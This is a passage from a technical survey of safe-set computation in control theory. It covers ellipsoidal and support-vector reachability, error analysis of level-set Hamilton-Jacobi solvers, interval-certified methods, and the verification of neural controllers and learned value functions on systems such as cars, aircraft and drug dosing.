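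**Ellipsoids** are far more compact. In d dimensions, an ellipsoid's centre and shape take d(d + 3)/2 numbers, or 35 for d = 7. But the intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the algorithm replaces it with the largest-volume ellipsoid that fits inside, which it finds by convex optimisation. Reach(S) isn't an ellipsoid either, so the algorithm uses an ellipsoid inside it that touches its boundary in a chosen direction. It repeats the whole recursion for several directions and takes the union of the results. Each replacement lies inside the set it replaces, so the final set is sound for the chosen horizon, but every step loses some volume.

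In a test by Kaynama and colleagues on a system like the trolley, shorter time steps reduced the loss, even though they required more intersections. With 13 steps over one unit of time, the result differed from an accurate grid solution at 8.7% of the grid points. With 377 steps, it differed at only 2.4%, because the sets changed so little from one step to the next that each replacement lost almost nothing.

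**Support vectors** give better accuracy. A support vector of a convex set is a point of the set that lies furthest in a given direction. Maidens and colleagues find such points for Kₙ directly, by solving one convex optimisation problem in nd variables for each direction. Since Kₙ is convex, the polytope spanned by these points lies inside it. The same calculation gives the extent of Kₙ in each direction, and so an outer approximation without further optimisation. The gap between the inner and outer approximations shows where more directions are needed.

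The two papers report these run times, on ordinary computers of the time:

| System | State variables | Sets | Horizon | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 in cruise | 4 | Ellipsoids | 2 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Muscle relaxant during surgery | 7 | Ellipsoids | 30 minutes | 986 seconds |
| Anaesthetic for a child | 6 | Support vectors | 90 minutes | 693 seconds |
| Temperature along a heated rod | 20 | Support vectors | 20 steps | 425 seconds |

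For the Boeing, a level-set program on a grid with 45 points per dimension took 5.4 hours. The saving in time is large, but the guarantee covers only two seconds of flight. Maidens and colleagues also tested chains of integrators, in which each variable is the rate of change of the one before. These had up to about 40 state variables and a horizon of 10 steps. From such tests, Mitchell estimates that the run time grows with the cube of the dimension for ellipsoids and with the square for support vectors.

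In the model of the anaesthetic propofol, the drug spreads from the blood into several kinds of tissue, some of which absorb it slowly, and its concentrations must stay within the limits that define K throughout the operation. Initial states with little of the drug in the slowest tissue were not viable, because the concentration there can't rise fast enough even at the maximum permitted infusion rate. The patient therefore needs a larger initial dose before that rate limit applies. Maidens and colleagues suggest switching the automatic system to a fallback mode when the patient's state leaves the kernel.

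Mitchell and his co-authors continued mainly with ellipsoids because support vectors have drawbacks. In 2015, Mitchell wrote that the support-vector method worked only in discrete time and did not produce a control law. Extending it to disturbances seemed to require non-convex optimisation, which can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The ellipsoidal method had none of these limitations and had already produced a discriminating kernel for a quadrotor model with twelve state variables.

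Mitchell also objected to the continuous-time model. Its best control often jumps between extremes at unpredictable moments, as when the trolley switches from full acceleration to full braking, but a digital controller can change its output only at fixed sampling times. A discrete-time analysis can miss a brief exit from the constraint set between samples. *Sampled-data* methods model a controller that holds u constant between samples while the system moves continuously. One version adds u to the state with u' = 0 and uses invariance kernels to follow the motion between samples. For the same kind of system, Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) developed an algorithm that approximates the viability kernel by sampling.

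The recursion does not require a linear system, but a nonlinear motion turns an ellipsoid or a polytope into a shape that neither can represent. Maidens and colleagues described scalable reachability for nonlinear systems as an open problem. For linear systems in continuous time, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* later gave inner and outer approximations of backward reachable sets under disturbances, with a run time that grows only polynomially with the dimension.

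## How do level-set solvers err, and can their error be bounded?

Level-set solvers, the standard programs for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, store a value of V at every grid point and step the equation ∂V/∂T = max{0, H(x, ∇V)} forward from V(x, 0) = h(x). They place the edge of the safe set where V crosses zero, usually between grid points. Placing the edge this way makes them accurate, but the computed edge may lie on either side of the true one.

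### One step of the solver

In one dimension, let V_j be the value at the grid point x_j and Δx the grid spacing. The solver first estimates the slope of V from both sides:

p⁻ = (V_j - V_{j-1})/Δx, p⁺ = (V_{j+1} - V_j)/Δx.

At a kink the two estimates differ, and the solver needs a rule that turns them into one value of H. Such a rule is a *numerical Hamiltonian*. The Lax-Friedrichs rule is

Ĥ = H(x_j, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + (α/2)(p⁺ - p⁻).

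The solver then replaces V_j with V_j + Δt max{0, Ĥ}. The term with α is *artificial dissipation*, which evens out differences between neighbouring values and keeps the scheme stable. For stability, α must be at least the largest value of |∂H/∂p|, the speed at which information travels across the grid. For the point on the line, with x' = x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and a grid from -2 to 2, the largest speed is 2.5.

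The time step is also limited, because each new value depends only on the nearest neighbours and information must therefore not travel more than one cell per step. For the Lax-Friedrichs rule this means Δt ≤ Δx/α, or 0.04 on the line with a spacing of 0.1. Mitchell's *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* lists setting this limit wrongly among the usual reasons computed values blow up.

Another rule, *upwinding*, uses only the slope on the side from which information arrives. More refined solvers estimate the slopes from several grid points. Mitchell and colleagues used a fifth-order formula for the slopes and a second- or third-order one for the time steps. The basic methods have changed little. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025), for example, combines upwinding, Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonians and Runge-Kutta time steps on graphics processors.

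### Errors on both sides

The difference p⁺ - p⁻ is positive in a valley of V and negative on a ridge, so dissipation raises valleys and lowers ridges. Linear interpolation between grid points has the same effect, because a straight line between two points on the graph of V lies above a valley and below a ridge. Raising V removes safe states from the set where V ≤ 0, and lowering V can add unsafe ones.

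On the line, V has a valley-shaped kink at x = 1/2. For a horizon of 3, the control can keep the point in K from any state up to 0.5249. An upwind solver with a spacing of 0.1 and time steps of 0.02 puts this edge slightly too high, at 0.5256, if one of its grid points is at 0.5. The error is less than 1% of a cell and comes from the time steps alone, since V is straight between 0.5 and 0.6. If the grid moves by half a cell, the kink falls between the grid points 0.45 and 0.55. The interpolated line then runs above V, and the computed edge drops to 0.504, which is too low for this horizon.

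A ridge can make a solver mark a lost state as safe. Suppose a disturbance moves a point by x' = d with |d| ≤ 1, and the point must avoid a narrow obstacle, so let h(x) = 0.02 - |x|. The disturbance can push the point from x = 0.1 to the middle of the obstacle in 0.1 units of time, so the true value at x = 0.1 is 0.02. The Lax-Friedrichs rule with α = 1, a spacing of 0.1 and two time steps of 0.05 gives -0.005, so the solver marks the state as safe. Without the dissipation in the second step, the result would have been 0.0075, and the solver would have marked the state as unsafe.

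Mitchell and colleagues designed their level-set schemes to be as accurate as possible, not to provide a guarantee, and they write that the error "may be of either sign".

### Stopping too early or too late

For an infinite horizon, a solver usually stops when V barely changes between steps. The exact V never falls as T grows, so any error from stopping early makes the computed kernel too large. In the earlier slow-drift example, x' = 0.001 on K = [0, 1], a solver that stops when V changes by less than 0.01 per unit of time would stop at once and return all of K, although the kernel is empty.

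Changing the starting function does not remove the problem. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) states that an iteration whose first guess overestimates the safe states still recovers the viability kernel if it converges. A program can therefore start from an old result that is too large, but its result may still be too large until the iteration converges.

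Running the solver for longer doesn't always help, because dissipation accumulates. In the earlier example on the line, with h capped at 1, a grid from -2 to 2 and α slightly above 2.5, the solver eventually returns an empty set instead of [-1/2, 1/2]. At the grid point with the lowest computed V, dissipation outweighs H and raises the value unless the neighbouring values are equally low, so the values can settle only when they all equal 1. Dissipation acts like random noise in the motion, which eventually drives the point out whatever the control does. A finer grid delays this but doesn't prevent it.

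### What convergence theory promises

Falcone and Ferretti (2016) review two theorems about such schemes in *Numerical methods for Hamilton–Jacobi type equations*. Both theorems require the scheme to be *monotone* and *consistent*. A scheme is monotone if raising some of the current values never lowers any value at the next time step. It is consistent if the numerical Hamiltonian equals H wherever the slopes on both sides agree. The Lax-Friedrichs scheme has both properties if the time step is within the scheme's limit.

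Crandall and Lions proved in 1984 that the error of such a scheme at any grid point is at most C√Δt up to a fixed time T, if Δx shrinks in proportion to Δt. Barles and Souganidis proved in 1991 that any monotone, stable and consistent scheme converges to the viscosity solution if a comparison principle holds (the property that makes the solution unique). Their theorem covers many more equations but gives no rate of convergence.

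Neither theorem gives a numerical bound on the error in a particular safe set, because the constant C is unspecified. Halving the guaranteed error takes a grid four times as fine, or 4ⁿ times as many points for n state variables, which is no better than Saint-Pierre's algorithm did on the line. As Falcone and Ferretti state it, the Crandall-Lions theorem also assumes that H depends only on the slope of V. In most safety problems H also depends on x, and the slopes can then grow with time, like eᵀ on the line. The solver of Mitchell and colleagues uses accurate fifth-order formulas that are not monotone, so neither theorem applies to it.

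Both theorems also apply to a fixed T as the grid is refined. On the line, the Lax-Friedrichs solution for any fixed horizon converges to the true solution as Δx shrinks, but the infinite-horizon limit on every grid is the empty set. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) says it is hard in practice to predict which grid is fine enough.

### From an error in V to an error in the set

If the computed V is known to be wrong by at most E everywhere, an engineer can approve the states with a computed value of at most -E, reject those above E, and treat the rest as undecided. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) proposes this for a solver based on random sampling, with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Its E adds up four sources of error, one of which doesn't shrink with more computation.

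The band of undecided states has a width of roughly 2E divided by the slope of V at the edge, so even a small E can leave a wide band where V is flat. With h discounted at rate 2 on the line, an error of 0.01 in V moves the edge from 0.5 to 0.641. With h capped at 1 on the line, V has a jump, so E is at least 0.75 for any continuous approximation. Subtracting that margin from an otherwise perfect V leaves only [-0.25, 0.25].

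### What the value function offers in return

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues judged the level-set method more accurate than viability algorithms. They tested their level-set solver on the game of two aircraft, which has an exact solution, using about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The largest error was about one grid cell and the average was below 3% of a cell. They did not run a viability algorithm on the same game. A viability algorithm can't locate the boundary within a cell, but it guarantees which side of the true boundary its error falls on, and it can directly handle state constraints and some discontinuous laws of motion.

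They also objected that a viability algorithm gives no information about states away from the boundary, whereas V measures the margin at every state. The gradient of V also supplies a control. With the signs used here, the best control minimises the maximum over d of ⟨∇V, f(x, u, d)⟩. In an example by Bansal and colleagues, a car moves at constant speed and the control is its turn rate. The turn rate multiplies only the derivative of V with respect to the heading, so the best control is to turn at the maximum rate in the direction that lowers V. Errors in V affect this choice, and near a kink in V a small error can reverse the turn.

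Both methods use a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis and four state variables, V takes 800 megabytes at eight bytes per value, while a set takes 12.5 megabytes at one bit per point. The level-set method can compensate with a coarser grid, because it locates the set's edge within a cell. The viability algorithm needs no time variable, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that its iterations take about as much computation as handling one would. With their solver, they found that problems in one to three dimensions ran fast enough for interactive work, and that those in four or five were slow but feasible.

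One way to reduce computing time is to drop a state variable and treat it as a disturbance. Mitchell reported in 2008 that the unsafe set for two aircraft took 20 minutes to compute in three dimensions, and 40 seconds in two dimensions with the relative heading treated as a disturbance. The exact solution of the two-dimensional problem overestimates the unsafe set, so the simplification doesn't classify any unsafe state as safe, but the solver's numerical errors remain.

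### Enclosing the value in every cell

Tabbara and colleagues, in work first posted in November 2025, replace the single number at each grid point with two bounds that hold throughout a cell. Their method applies to systems in discrete time, x⁺ = f(x, u), without a disturbance. For each cell it does the following:

1. It bounds h over the cell, using the value at the centre and a Lipschitz constant.
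2. For each control, it computes a box that contains every possible successor of every state in the cell, and lists all the cells that this box touches.
3. It repeatedly updates a pessimistic and an optimistic value. Both use the best control, but the pessimistic value assumes the worst cell on the list and the optimistic value assumes the best one.

A negative pessimistic value certifies that the whole cell is safe. An optimistic value of zero or more proves that every state in the cell is lost, because the paper counts touching the edge h = 0 as a failure. The method splits undecided cells in half along their longest side and recomputes both values.

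On the line, suppose each step lasts 0.1 units of time and the control is -1/2, 0 or 1/2. The true edge is still 0.5.

| Cell width | Certified safe up to | Proved lost beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.55 |

The jump in V is not a problem here because the method uses only the signs of the two bounds, even if the bounds are far apart in an undecided cell.

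The pessimistic bound holds even if the program tests only some of the permitted controls, since having fewer choices can't help the controller. The optimistic bound holds only if the program accounts for all of them, because an untested control might save a state that the program marks as lost. If the set of controls is finite, the program can test each one. Tabbara and colleagues show that the bound also holds for a continuous range of controls if f is Lipschitz in u and the program enlarges each box to cover the controls between the tested ones.

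### Does the guarantee last forever?

Tabbara and colleagues treat two kinds of problem, which differ in when the program may stop. In a *reach-avoid* problem, the system must reach a target without failing first. With a discount, both bounds are valid after every iteration, so the program can stop at any time. The pessimistic calculation first certifies only the cells that already lie in the target, then adds others as it finds safe routes from them to the target.

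In an *avoid* problem, which defines the viability kernel, the system only has to stay in K. The method uses no discount here, because a discount would make the value zero at every safe state and no bound could then certify any of them. The pessimistic calculation starts from h and removes cells from the certified set as dangers appear, so its result is valid only once the values stop changing, which always happens because they come from a finite list. The final pessimistic value never rises along a trajectory that follows the computed control, so the state stays in K over an infinite horizon. The optimistic bound is valid at every iteration, so if it reaches zero at iteration k, every control fails within k steps.

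The guarantee does not cover the time between steps. In one test, a car moves at speed 1 around an obstacle of radius 1.3, and the program checks its position every 0.3 seconds. A car driving straight could cut about 0.009 into the obstacle between two checks. The tests also compute successor states by ordinary numerical integration, which introduces error. Tabbara and colleagues suggest using validated integrators to account for that error, and leave continuous time to future work.

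For this car, the avoid calculation on 1.73 million cells converged after 89 iterations. It certified 56% of the cells as safe and 27% as lost, and left 17% undecided. Simulations of 1,000 steps from a random state in each certified safe cell produced no violations.

### Results on five systems

The main tests are reach-avoid problems with a finite set of controls, run on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. "Decided" is the share of the state space that the method certified as either inside or outside the reach-avoid set.

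| System | State variables | Run time | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Car at constant speed, no refinement | 3 | 2.9 s | 83% |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Point mass in the plane | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Car with variable speed and steering | 5 | 64 s | 11.5% |

The five-dimensional result is from the eighth round of refinement, because the ninth ran out of memory. Storing the lists of successors takes a lot of memory, and splitting only the undecided cells does not remove the exponential growth.

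For the car at constant speed, Tabbara and colleagues compared their method with two existing programs. ROCS 2.0, which also computes guaranteed inner approximations, took 18 seconds at a similar resolution and 1,443 seconds at a finer one, and both times certified a smaller region than their method did. Mitchell's level-set toolbox took 8,046 seconds and gave no guarantee. Its run time is not directly comparable, because it solved a continuous-time problem over a 25-second horizon, while the new method used 0.3-second time steps and three possible turn rates.

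A theorem also gives the rate at which the bounds tighten, but only for discounted reach-avoid problems in which the discount factor times the Lipschitz constant of one step is below 1. For the car, this requires a discount factor below about 0.74, and the main test used 0.96. The bounds were still valid in that test, but the theorem could not be used to predict how tight they would be.

### Does it matter whether the program stores a set or a function?

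Soundness depends on enclosing the discretisation error, not on whether a solver stores values or sets. In the avoid case, a cell's pessimistic value stays negative in the next round exactly when its bound on h is negative and some control leads only into cells whose values are negative now. The set-valued algorithm that lets an opponent choose the discretisation error uses the same rule to keep cells. The optimistic value corresponds in the same way to Saint-Pierre's algorithm with dilation. If the dilation is too small, a set-valued program can err in either direction, just as a level-set solver can.

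Storing a function is still useful because one calculation gives a safe set for every margin. For example, if a cell has a pessimistic value of -0.1, some control keeps h at or below -0.1 forever from any state in that cell. But a bound that must hold throughout a cell can't locate the set's edge inside it, so the guaranteed method loses the accuracy for which Mitchell and colleagues preferred the level-set method.

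## What changes when a neural network is part of the system?

A trained network may compute the control, replace the law of motion or store the safe set. The definitions of viability theory and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability still apply, but it becomes harder to bound where the system can go in one step, and every sound method described so far depends on such a bound.

### When the controller is already fixed

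If a network π supplies the control, the law of motion becomes x' = f(x, π(x)), which gives each state a single velocity. The usual kinds of network are Lipschitz, so if f is Lipschitz too, each starting state has exactly one trajectory. Requiring some trajectory to stay in K is then the same as requiring every trajectory to stay in K, so the viability kernel of this *closed loop* is also its invariance kernel. The normal test no longer includes a minimum over u and becomes ⟨n, f(x, π(x))⟩ ≤ 0.

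If a disturbance remains, the test is

max over d of ⟨n, f(x, π(x), d)⟩ ≤ 0.

With no choice of u left, the order of moves can't matter, so the discriminating and leadership kernels are the same set.

That set can be much smaller than the one a better controller could hold. Suppose a network on the line returns -1.2x, cut off at ±1/2. Without a disturbance, it keeps the point in K from every state in [-1/2, 1/2], which is the whole viability kernel. With |d| ≤ 0.2, its kernel is empty. A constant push of 0.2 to the right drives the point out of K from anywhere in the right half of the line, because the velocity between 0 and about 0.417 is 0.2 - 0.2x, which is positive, and further out the control has reached its limit and is too weak to stop the point. A constant push to the left drives it out from the left half in the same way. A controller that pushed harder near 0 could hold [-0.3, 0.3]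 against the same disturbance.

### The cost of a steep network

Now suppose the network returns -50x, cut off at ±1/2. Without a disturbance its kernel is again [-1/2, 1/2], but the algorithms that use a Lipschitz constant ℓ have trouble finding it. The drift has slope 1 and the network has slope up to 50, so the obvious bound for the closed loop is ℓ = 51. With the speed bound M = 1.5 and time steps of τ = 0.1, the error at the edge is

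Mℓτ/2 = 1.5 × 51 × 0.1/2 ≈ 3.8.

Because K is only 2 wide, Saint-Pierre's dilated algorithm deletes no points from it, and the version that lets an opponent choose the error deletes them all. An error of 0.05 requires τ to be about 0.0013. If the grid is to add at most another 0.05, it then needs about 32,000 points across K, or about a billion in total if there are two such state variables.

Yet this network is steep only between -0.01 and 0.01. Near the edge of the kernel its output is constant, so a local constant of 1 would be enough. Programs that verify networks exploit this by bounding the output separately on each cell.

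The network in the example needs only two neurons:

π(x) = 1/2 - r(50x + 1/2) + r(50x - 1/2), with r(z) = max{0, z}.

The function r is called *ReLU*, and a neuron is active when its input is positive. For the cell 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, the simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 20.5 and 25.5 and the second's between 19.5 and 24.5, so π(x) lies between -5.5 and 4.5. These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful, because the calculation doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

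A better method keeps each neuron's output as a linear function of x. Both neurons are active throughout the cell, so their outputs are 50x + 1/2 and 50x - 1/2. The x cancels, and the bound is exactly -1/2. With local bounds like this one, the dilated algorithm's edge error for τ = 0.1 returns to 0.075, its value without a network.

If a neuron switches between active and inactive within the cell, no single line describes its output, so the program encloses it between two lines. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such linear bounds are sound but may be too loose to prove anything on their own. When they are, verifiers split the cell, or treat the active and inactive cases of a neuron separately, until each part is settled.

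A discrete-time method avoids time-step error but not the problem of steepness. Tabbara and colleagues enclose the successors of a cell by multiplying the cell's radius by one Lipschitz constant for the whole domain. For x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + π(x)), the obvious constant is 6.1, although neighbouring states near the edge of the kernel spread apart by a factor of only 1.1.

### Proving a set for a given controller

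A regulator may have to judge a vendor's trained neural controller without changing it. For this case, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for a set that the closed loop maps into itself in one time step. A state that starts in such a set stays there forever.

An existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, can prove that a network maps a given box into itself, but few closed loops have a box-shaped invariant set. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network that changes the coordinates. They fix a cube in the new coordinates and adjust the second network until the closed loop appears to map the cube into itself. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it does. If the proof succeeds, mapping the cube back to the original coordinates gives a curved invariant set. Flawed training can make the proof fail, but it can't lead to a false guarantee, because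 the training only produces a candidate for the verifier to check.

The method found a set for all 45 trained controllers: 20 for a pendulum with two state variables, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart with four, and five for a simplified aircraft with six. The baseline, a method that normally retrains the controller together with the set, found no sets when the controller was kept fixed.

The sets were typically smaller than the preferred size experts had specified for each system. The median pendulum set had an area of 1.31, compared with a preferred 1.8. The aircraft sets had volumes of about 0.012, roughly 0.02% of the preferred 51.2. Their extent along each axis is still between 0.25 and 2.7, so they must be thin and curved. Based on the median figures, such a set fills about 0.3% of the smallest box around it, so a starting state chosen at random from that box would almost always fall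 outside the set.

An invariant set guarantees safety only if it also lies inside K, and the search doesn't enforce this. Some of the cart-pole sets stretched over 3.0 units of cart position, whereas the experts had preferred 0.7. Establishing safety therefore requires a separate check that the set contains no unsafe states, including those the system passes through between time steps.

### A learned model with the control left free

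When the network models the dynamics, the control can still be chosen freely. In discrete time, the next state is x⁺ = f(x, u), where f contains the network. To find a sound set, a program must decide for each box of states whether a single control u sends the entire box into the current set. There are infinitely many controls to consider, and the network's output may depend on them in a complicated way.

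Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, used a mixed-integer solver for this search. Such a solver handles linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. A ReLU network is linear once the set of active neurons is fixed, so each neuron gets a 0-or-1 variable for its state. For each box of states, the solver looks for a control whose successor box fits inside the current set. If it finds none, the program splits the box of states and tries the parts, deleting those that still fail at the smallest permitted size. It repeats this over the whole set until the set stops changing.

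The test case was a car five metres long and two metres wide that must stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide at 6 m/s. The two state variables describe the sideways positions of its rear and front. The model was a network with two hidden layers of eight and four neurons, and the steering angle was limited to 5°. With 32 boxes along each axis, the method finished after 27 rounds. It called the solver 5,478 times at an average of 0.0765 seconds per call, or about seven minutes in total. With steering of up to 20°, the entire square of permitted states was invariant.

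Each mixed-integer optimisation problem grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. The method also requires ReLU neurons.

### Replacing the solver with a finite list of controls

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, removed the solver. Their law of motion is the sum of a known part f₀ and a network that corrects it. (Either part may be zero.) For each box of states, they enclose every component of the next state between two functions that are linear in u, apart from a constant:

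a·u + c ≤ fᵢ(x, u) ≤ a'·u + c' for every x in the box.

The method bounds f₀ with a Taylor expansion around the centre of the box and an interval bound on the second-order remainder. It bounds the network by carrying linear bounds through the layers, as in the two-neuron example, and then taking the worst case over x in the box. Adding the two gives a *control-affine enclosure*, a box of possible successors whose sides move at constant rates as u changes.

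On the line, one time step of length 0.1 gives x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u. Suppose the current set is [-0.45, 0.45] and the program is testing the box [0.40, 0.41]. The successors lie in

[0.44 + 0.1u, 0.451 + 0.1u].

As u varies, this interval can start or stop fitting inside the current set only when one of its ends crosses 0.45 or -0.45. Within |u| ≤ 1/2, that happens at u = -0.01 and u = 0.1. These two values divide the controls into three ranges, so testing one control from each (-0.3, 0.05 and 0.3) is enough. Only -0.3 makes the interval fit, so the program keeps the box.

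With more state variables, the current set is a union of boxes, and the program lists the coordinates of all their sides. The controls that place a given side of the successor box at one of these coordinates form a point if there is one control variable, a line if there are two, and a *hyperplane* in general. The hyperplanes divide the space of controls into finitely many regions. Ye and colleagues prove that the answer is constant on each region, so the program needs to test only one control value per region.

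The number of regions depends heavily on the number of controls. With one control, N crossing points divide a line into N + 1 intervals, whereas with two controls, N lines can divide a plane into about N²/2 regions. A finer division of the state space produces more crossings.

To save time, the program tests only the regions, not the boundaries between them, so it may miss a control that works only on a boundary. On the line, the state 1/2 can stay in the kernel only under u = -1/2, which is an endpoint of the permitted range. With boxes 0.01 wide, the algorithm would settle at 0.49 instead of 0.50, which is slightly too small but still sound.

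The enclosures become looser when they cover a wide range of controls, so Ye and colleagues also divide the controls into slices and compute an enclosure for each. They then run two algorithms.

- **Inner algorithm.** Start with all of K. Keep each box for which some control sends the whole successor box into the current set. Split the boxes that fail, and discard those that still fail at the smallest permitted size. Repeat until the set stops changing.
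- **Outer algorithm.** Start with no boxes marked as lost. Mark a box if, for every slice of controls, all possible successors lie outside K or in boxes already marked. Repeat until no new box qualifies. This procedure is adapted from Monnet and colleagues, whose interval method did not involve networks.

One theorem guarantees that the control can keep the state in the inner set forever, whatever the box size and number of slices. This holds because every state in the set belongs to a box with a control that sends the whole box back into the set. A second theorem guarantees that every marked box lies outside the viability kernel. Both algorithms must stop because there are finitely many boxes of the smallest permitted size.

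The inner set may be empty, and some boxes usually remain undecided. If a control sends x into the interior of the current set, a small enough box around x will pass the exact inclusion test. But Ye and colleagues give no bound on the size of the undecided region for a given resolution, and leave that to future work.

### What the two examples show

Ye and colleagues repeated the lane-keeping problem with a newly trained network of the same size. With 32 boxes per axis and steering of up to 5°, the inner algorithm took 0.35 seconds, compared with about seven minutes of solver time for the older method. The computers differed, and the new method used a graphics card, so the algorithm may account for only part of the speedup. With 1,024 boxes per axis, the inner algorithm took 3.81 seconds. With steering of up to 10°, the times ranged from 0.22 to 0.86 seconds.

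In the other example, a swimmer or small craft moves through a fixed turbulent flow in a square and must not leave it. The craft can add a velocity of up to 0.5 in each direction. A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons describes the flow. Its neurons use the smooth function tanh, which the mixed-integer method can't handle. The inner algorithm took the following times:

| Boxes per axis | Run time |
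|---|---|
| 1,024 | 79.5 s |
| 2,048 | 245.1 s |
| 4,096 | 2,056.3 s |

This network is far larger, but its only input is the position. The control is added outside the network, so changing u only shifts the successor box. Only the lane-keeping example, whose network has twelve hidden neurons, tests the method on a network that takes the control as an input.

Both examples have two state variables. At 4,096 boxes per axis, the program handles up to 17 million boxes. With four state variables at the same resolution, the maximum would be about 280 trillion.

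### The guarantee covers the model, not the plant

Ye and colleagues prove theorems about the network. In the lane-keeping example, the network approximates a simple formula for a car, and the formula approximates a real car. The reported mean squared error between network and formula corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 millimetres, which is half the width of the smallest boxes. The largest error may be greater, since an average over test samples doesn't bound it. Li and colleagues also leave the mismatch between model and car to future work.

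An engineer who knows a bound E on the model's error can correct for it by treating the error as a disturbance and enlarging every successor box by E. In the earlier example, the model x' = 0.8x + u differs from the true system x' = x + u by at most 0.2 within K. Allowing for a disturbance of that size shrinks the computed set from [-0.625, 0.625] to [-0.375, 0.375], which is sound. Bounding the error separately at each state, by 0.2|x|, gives the true kernel, [-0.5, 0.5].

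E is hard to obtain because it has to hold at states where nobody has taken a measurement. This requires knowledge of the plant that the network can't supply, such as a limit on how fast the plant's behaviour changes from one state to the next. Neither lane-keeping study includes such a bound.

### Learning the safe set itself

Learning can also replace the grid that stores a kernel. *Approximating Viability Kernels with Support Vector Machines* (Deffuant, Chapel and Martin, 2007) does this with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points. In each round of the algorithm, the classifier separates the surviving states from the deleted ones. Because the boundary is smooth, a program can search for a suitable control by following a gradient instead of trying every control on a list.

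In 2023, Asia La Rocca, Matteo Saveriano and Andrea Del Prete published a method for robot arms called VBOC. It solves optimal control problems to find states on the boundary of the viability kernel, then trains a neural network on those states. They tested it on systems with up to six state variables, where a fine grid would be impractical.

A network needs no grid, and its memory use need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But its output between the training points is only an estimate, so even a very accurate network may classify some states as safe when failure is unavoidable from them. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) cites this kind of approximation error as the reason for using mixed-integer programming to certify a learned safe set.

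The same problem arises when a network learns the value function V. Only errors that lower V can make a lost state look safe, so an engineer can aim for a function W that satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as an inequality:

max{ h(x) - W, -∂W/∂T + H(x, ∇W) } ≤ 0.

If this holds everywhere, the earlier argument for the stationary equation gives V ≤ W, so every state with W ≤ 0 is safe up to the horizon. *ConDR* (2026) trains a network towards such a one-sided solution, using the opposite sign for V. This pushes the errors in the safe direction, but training alone doesn't show that the inequality holds at every state.

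*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* uses a solver called dReal to search the whole domain for a state where the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation or its initial condition by more than a chosen tolerance. If dReal finds one, the network trains further on that region. If dReal proves that there is none, the tolerances give sound inner and outer approximations of the reachable set. An error of at most ε₁ in the initial condition and ε₂ in the equation can add up to ε₁ + ε₂T by time T, so the safety margin has to grow with the time horizon, and the bound doesn't give a set that is safe for all time.

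### Certifying a learned set for all time

An infinite-horizon certificate doesn't require W to be close to V. For a closed loop x⁺ = g(x) in discrete time, two conditions are enough:

- If W(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If W(x) ≤ 0, then W(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that the set where W ≤ 0 lies inside K, and the second makes that set invariant. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a network until a verifier can prove both conditions at every state. They obtained certified value functions for all nine control tasks in their benchmark.

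Finding the violations takes a lot of computation. A gradient-based search can miss some of them, and the program then calls the exact verifier too early, which finds another violation, and training has to start again. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for whole regions of violations instead. They train random decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, pick out the boxes where violations occur, and draw training examples from them. The guarantee still comes from the exact verifier at the end.

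The table compares the two searches. The certified share is the fraction of the policy's own safe set that the certificate covers. A state counts as safe if a 100-step simulation from it stays in K. All figures are averages over three random starts.

| System | State variables | Gradient search: certified share | Total time | Region search: certified share | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
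| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Small race car | 4 | None within 150 minutes | – | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

The region search does not improve the size of the cart-pole set. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the set's curved boundary, which axis-aligned boxes fit badly. Finding violations by uniform random sampling worked for the pendulum, but for the robot arm it produced no certificate within 5,000 rounds of training, while the region search produced one in about 2,100.

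These certificates work with six state variables partly because the problem is easier than the one Ye and colleagues address. The policy is fixed, so the verifier does not have to search for a control. The certified set therefore lies inside the closed-loop kernel of that one policy, and even a 97% share could be a small part of the viability kernel. The value network is also small, with two layers of 32 neurons in the main tests.

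The proof again concerns a network model, this time of the closed loop. Clement and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the model agrees exactly with the real closed loop at every certified state. They suggest adding a margin to cover any difference, but they did not use one in their tests. For the race car, the verified model also assumes that the free space on either side stays constant. The car was tested in a physics simulator with randomly placed obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay. The certified policy on its own hit an obstacle in four of five runs, but a supervisor that used the certificate to choose between two controllers completed all five.

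## Can a kernel keep a learning controller safe while it acts?

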